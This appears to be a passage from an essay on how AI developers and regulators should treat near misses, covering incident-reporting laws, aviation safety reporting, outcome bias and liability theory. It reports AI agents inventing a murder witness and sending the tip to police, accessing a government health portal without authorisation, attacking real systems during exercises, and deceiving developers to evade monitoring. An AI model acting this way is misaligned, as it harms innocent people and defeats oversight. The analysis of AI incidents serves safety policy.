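Suppose the filter had missed the tip, and detectives had spent a week on it and questioned an innocent man. The model would have made the same choice on the same evidence, so Anthropic would have had the same reasons to prevent a repeat. After the actual incident, Anthropic shut down the automated test, added a validation step for future tests, turned off internet access for all its internal testing and began changing how it trains its models. Each of these steps reduces the chance of another false tip, whether or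 not the first one caused harm.

Other parts of the response should depend on the result. If the tip had caused harm, Anthropic would have owed the man an apology and perhaps compensation, and would have had to help the police work out which of their leads were false. Because the tip went to spam, none of this was needed.

Telling the police quickly is one of the steps that shouldn't depend on the result. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and alerted the police on 7 October. The police searched their records only after that, and found that the site had marked the tip as spam. So for nine days Anthropic presumably couldn't rule out that a detective was following up an invented sighting. It had to decide how fast to call before it knew that the mistake was harmless, so the harmless result can't justify the wait. The police called the whole delay, counted from July, "unacceptable".

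Australia had a similar dispute over a more serious act. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of the country's public health insurance system and accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The agent was working on a health research task at the time (Health Tech World, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, 2026, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). He also complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

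Albanese could say only that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that the agent might also have compromised three other government systems. An incident can therefore look harmless because nobody has finished checking. If a company waits for proof of harm before reporting an incident, the victims may not discover the harm in time to limit it.

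Developers can also check whether an agent would have done the same thing if harm had been more likely. Anthropic did this after more serious incidents, in which Claude models took offensive actions against real systems during hacking exercises. Its researchers edited the record of a run to add stronger signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was now more likely, but still attacked. This result is much better evidence about how the model chooses than the amount of damage in the original incidents.

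### Which harmless events do companies have to report?

Governments have started to demand reports of such events. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, writes that a US task force took its first action after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. The task force has told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). How far this duty reaches depends on what counts as an incident.

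Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Every item on the list is something that has already happened. However, Article 20 of the same Act adds a duty that applies even if no one has been harmed. If the provider of a high-risk AI system learns that the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must investigate and tell the authorities.

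California's SB 53, a 2025 law for developers of the most advanced models, defines four categories of "critical safety incident", three of which require harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no harm results, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers have 15 days to report any of these incidents to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

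The OECD uses separate terms for the two kinds of event, "incident" and "hazard", and counts anything that could plausibly lead to an incident as a hazard. The table applies all three sets of definitions to four invented events, assuming that each law covers the model and the place where the event happens.

| Event | Serious incident under the EU AI Act? | Critical safety incident under SB 53? | OECD term |
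|---|---|---|---|
| A false tip goes to spam | No | No | Hazard |
| A false tip leads to a wrongful arrest | Probably, as a breach of fundamental rights | Only if someone dies or is injured | Incident |
| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, with no further effect | No | Yes, if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Hazard |
| A developer loses control of a model and someone dies | Yes | Yes | Incident |

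The model made the same choice in the first two rows. The Medicare breach would probably also fall outside both legal definitions if the agent really accessed no personal information.

Rules based on danger are harder to write. Almost any odd action by an agent "could plausibly" lead to harm, so a duty to report every hazard might bury the few important reports under thousands of trivial ones. A stricter test like the one in SB 53 avoids this, but the developer has to judge whether its own model's behaviour shows a materially higher risk.

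European data-protection law offers a workable compromise. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, an organisation that discovers a personal data breach must notify the regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. This duty applies without proof that a thief has used the data. An AI law could similarly require a report of any unauthorised action on an outside system unless the developer can show that the risk was negligible. Both the false tip and the Medicare breach would then have to be reported.

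### When a near miss looks like a success

Reports of near misses are useful only if people recognise one when they see it, and experiments suggest that they often don't. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), asked students, NASA staff and contractors to rate Chris, a fictional manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. Under time pressure, Chris had skipped the investigation of a possible design flaw and gone without a review by colleagues. Every participant read about the same decisions but only one of three endings:

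- **Success.** The spacecraft worked without any problem.
- **Near miss.** The flaw caused a problem, but the sun happened to be in a position that let the spacecraft keep sending data.
- **Failure.** The flaw caused the same problem, the sun happened to be in the wrong position, and the spacecraft was lost.

Participants rated Chris about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure. The low rating after the failure is ordinary outcome bias. The high rating after the near miss is more worrying, because those participants had learned that the flaw was real and that only the position of the sun had saved the mission. They had better evidence against Chris's decisions than participants who read about the success, but didn't use it.

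Near misses can also make people take more risks themselves. In another of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on in dangerous weather. Those who knew that the rover had come through similar weather unharmed were more willing to drive, although the stated odds of damage were the same for everyone. NASA made a similar mistake with the space shuttle. Foam had broken off the fuel tank on many flights without disaster, and managers came to regard the foam loss as a maintenance issue. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged the wing of *Columbia*, which broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

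It isn't always a mistake to feel safer after a lucky escape, since a clean run is weak evidence of low risk. But a near miss is different from a clean run. Suppose an agent that cleans up servers sends a dangerous command in either 1 run in 1,000 or 1 run in 20, and the developer thinks these equally likely. Suppose also that half of these commands happen to miss anything important. If the developer sees one dangerous command in the log of a single run, the probability that the agent has the higher rate becomes

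0.05 / (0.05 + 0.001) ≈ 98%

whether or not the command destroyed anything. A developer who records only that no data was lost would instead calculate

0.975 / (0.975 + 0.9995) ≈ 49.4%

and feel very slightly safer. The two developers have watched the same run.

Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), found that people took fewer precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. This held for decisions about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. An incident report that opens with "minimal real-world impact" encourages the first reading. The report could open just as accurately with the fact that the model had invented a witness in a murder case and sent the statement to the police.

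### How aviation collects near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood an approach instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

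Partly as a result, the US aviation regulator (the FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others confidentially report errors and close calls. NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, runs the system. It removes the names and sends out warnings. The system has received more than two million reports.

People have a strong reason to report. The FAA can't use a report to punish the person who sent it. If it learns of the violation another way, it generally waives the penalty as long as the person reported within ten days and the violation was not deliberate. But these protections exclude accidents and crimes, so a pilot who descends too early can get immunity if the plane misses the mountain, but not if it hits something.

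This treats equally careless people differently because of luck, but for a good reason. An accident will come to light anyway, so the FAA doesn't need to offer leniency to learn about it, whereas a near miss may be known only to the crew. A similar policy might work for AI developers. If regulators punished the false tip as severely as one that led to a wrongful arrest, companies would have less reason to search old logs for harmless mistakes. Leniency should depend on prompt reporting, so a developer that withheld a report for months would lose it, as a pilot does after ten days.

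Even aviation learns less from near misses than it could. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines improved after accidents, including other companies' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that carried no clear warning. Nobody can tell from reports how common an error is, either, because people choose what to report. AI developers have an advantage because they can search every log for a particular action instead of waiting for someone to admit it.

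### Why let results count at all?

Harm is usually easier to prove than risk. When an agent deletes a database, everyone can see that the data is gone. To penalise a company for a harmless clean-up without a backup, a regulator would have to show that the risk was too high. On the server, skipping the backup is the worse choice only if the chance of losing data is above about 1 in 500. A company could argue that its risk was 1 in 1,000, and honest experts might disagree about that estimate.

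Lawmakers often avoid arguing over how risky an act was by banning something easy to measure. A speeding driver can be fined without anyone estimating how likely a crash was. A rule that agents must complete a backup before they delete anything would work the same way, because a reviewer could check the log to see whether the agent obeyed. Such rules suit familiar dangers but can miss new ones, as when nobody had thought to write a rule against inventing witnesses on police websites.

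Victims also need help, whatever anyone thinks of the decision. A customer who has lost years of records needs them restored or needs compensation, while one whose records survived needs neither.

Penalizing only the harmful mistakes also takes less investigation. Suppose a company's agents perform 10,000 clean-ups without a backup, each with a 2% chance of destroying a customer's data. Each loss does 1,010 points more harm than a clean-up in which the data survives. A court could look only at the 200 or so cases in which customers lost data and charge the company 1,010 points for each, or 202,000 in total. Or a regulator could inspect all 10,000 and charge 20.2 points for each, the average harm. The total is the same, but the regulator has to examine 50 times as many cases.

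If the company has to pay for every loss, it also has good reason to choose well. Skipping the backup saves it 2 points a run but costs it 20.2 on average in damages. The company can work this out from its own knowledge of the risk, which is often better than the regulator's. Steven Shavell made this a central point in his economic analysis *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He also argued that liability gives a company too little incentive to take care when it can't afford the full damages or is likely to escape being sued. If the server company could pay at most 50 points for a loss, skipping the backup would still save it 2 points a run but cost it only 1 on average in damages.

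### Lewis's lottery

This argument from cost and incentives leaves open whether it is fair for only one of two equally careless companies to pay. The philosopher David Lewis offered a possible defence of such unequal treatment in criminal law in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989). In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy with equal malice and equally careful aim. Dee hits and Dum misses. The law punishes Dee much more severely, though the only difference between them is luck.

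Lewis asks us to imagine an openly random punishment in which everyone convicted of trying to kill someone draws a straw, and those who draw a short one get the severe penalty. Dee and Dum would face the same risk, so in one sense they would get the same punishment, even if only one of them drew a short straw. We could also match each offender's chance of a severe penalty to the chance of death he imposed on his victim. A man who fired from close range would draw from a bundle with more short straws.

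Finally, we don't need any straws, because the shot itself was a random event with exactly the right odds. If we give the severe penalty whenever the victim dies, each offender has the same chance of receiving it as his victim had of dying. Our apparently unequal punishment of equal wrongs may therefore be a lottery that treats both offenders equally. Lewis thinks such a lottery is at least not obviously unjust and that our own practice can be no worse, but he doesn't claim to have proved that the lottery would be just.

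One weakness is that we normally use lotteries for things we can't divide. If two patients need one kidney, tossing a coin is fair because half a kidney is no use to either. But a court can divide years in prison. If Dee and Dum deserve the same punishment, the court could give both a medium sentence, and it is hard to see what a lottery would add.

The lottery also favours people who are bad at crime. A poor shot who wants his enemy dead as much as Dee does has a better chance of a light sentence. People who think punishment should fit the risk imposed may welcome this, but those who think it should fit the intention won't. Lewis's argument also defends only the difference in penalty. A court that convicts Dee of murder condemns him for something worse than what Dum did, and the argument doesn't justify that harsher condemnation.

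Careless acts raise a further problem, because most people whose carelessness does no harm are never identified. The police catch many people who shoot and miss, but hardly anyone investigates a driver whose unchecked brakes caused no harm that day. He faced the same risk of punishment as the unlucky driver when he set out, which is all that Lewis's argument requires, but he may never learn that he was in a lottery and has no reason to change.

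The argument works better for companies than for people. Dee serves his sentence only once, so he can't average out his luck, but a company with 10,000 clean-ups will pay close to the average. A small company can get the same effect by buying insurance. A fine also doesn't express personal condemnation the way a murder conviction does. If companies know in advance that they will pay for the losses they cause, they have little reason to complain that a lucky rival paid less.

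### Small harms that reveal large risks

The threat of paying damages does little to discourage a company from running a small risk of an enormous catastrophe, because the company can't pay more than it owns and insurers won't cover unlimited losses. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that shows its developer was also risking an uninsurable one, the court should make the developer pay for that risk too.

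The payment would be punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation and usually reserves for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil wants courts to award them even without malice or recklessness. In one of his examples, an AI system has to run a clinical trial of a risky drug and can't recruit enough people honestly. It deceives or coerces some people into taking part, and they suffer side effects. The harm is limited, but the developer could not have been confident that a system willing to do this would do nothing worse.

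In simplified form, the extra damages would be

(chance of the catastrophe × uninsurable part of the harm) / chance of a smaller case that reaches court

Suppose releasing a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, of which insurance could cover $100 billion. The expected uninsurable harm is $900 billion / 10,000, or $90 million. If there is a 10% chance that the same fault will first cause a smaller harm that ends up in court, the court should set damages at $90 million / 0.1 = $900 million. On average, the developer would pay $90 million, so it has a reason to spend up to that amount on removing the risk.

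Weil would set damages higher when the precautions that could have prevented a small harm would also have made a catastrophe less likely. If a chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund, the mistake may not be evidence of catastrophic risk, and in that case the chatbot's developer should pay only for the refund.

Under the proposal, a developer may have to pay even if the catastrophe it risked never happens, but whether it pays depends on another kind of luck. Of ten developers that take the same risk, about nine will pay nothing and one will pay $900 million. This is Lewis's lottery with companies in place of Dee and Dum, though fewer of the objections apply to it, for the reasons above.

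Estimating the chance of disaster is a more serious difficulty, because nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to base it on. If a jury put the chance at 1 in 1,000, the award in the example would be $9 billion; at 1 in 100,000, it would be $90 million. Weil can fairly answer that a rough estimate is better than the present practice, which in effect puts the uninsurable part of the risk at zero. But a developer can't plan around an award that might be off by a factor of a hundred.

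American courts might also refuse to make such awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages will seldom be constitutional if they are ten or more times the compensation. If the drug trial had caused $1 million of harm, Weil's damages would be 900 times that. He has some support in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the court upheld punitive damages 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case, who would include nearly all the potential victims of a catastrophe. Legislation could settle some of these questions, though not the constitutional ones.

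A developer facing a $900 million award would have a strong motive to conceal small harms or pay victims to keep quiet, whereas aviation's reporting system brings such incidents to light. The developer might also go bankrupt before paying. Weil would therefore require developers of dangerous systems to carry insurance, so that an insurer with its own money at stake inspects them in advance. A model might also behave well until it was able to do enormous damage, and then no earlier case would have reached a court as a warning.

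The proposal also works only if a victim can sue. The false tip in Philadelphia went to spam and harmed nobody enough to support a claim, so no court could have used it to make Anthropic pay for the risk it revealed. If a detective had acted on the tip and arrested an innocent man, the man could have sued, and the court could have considered what else a model that invents witnesses might do. The model had the same fault and was equally dangerous whether or not anyone acted on the tip.
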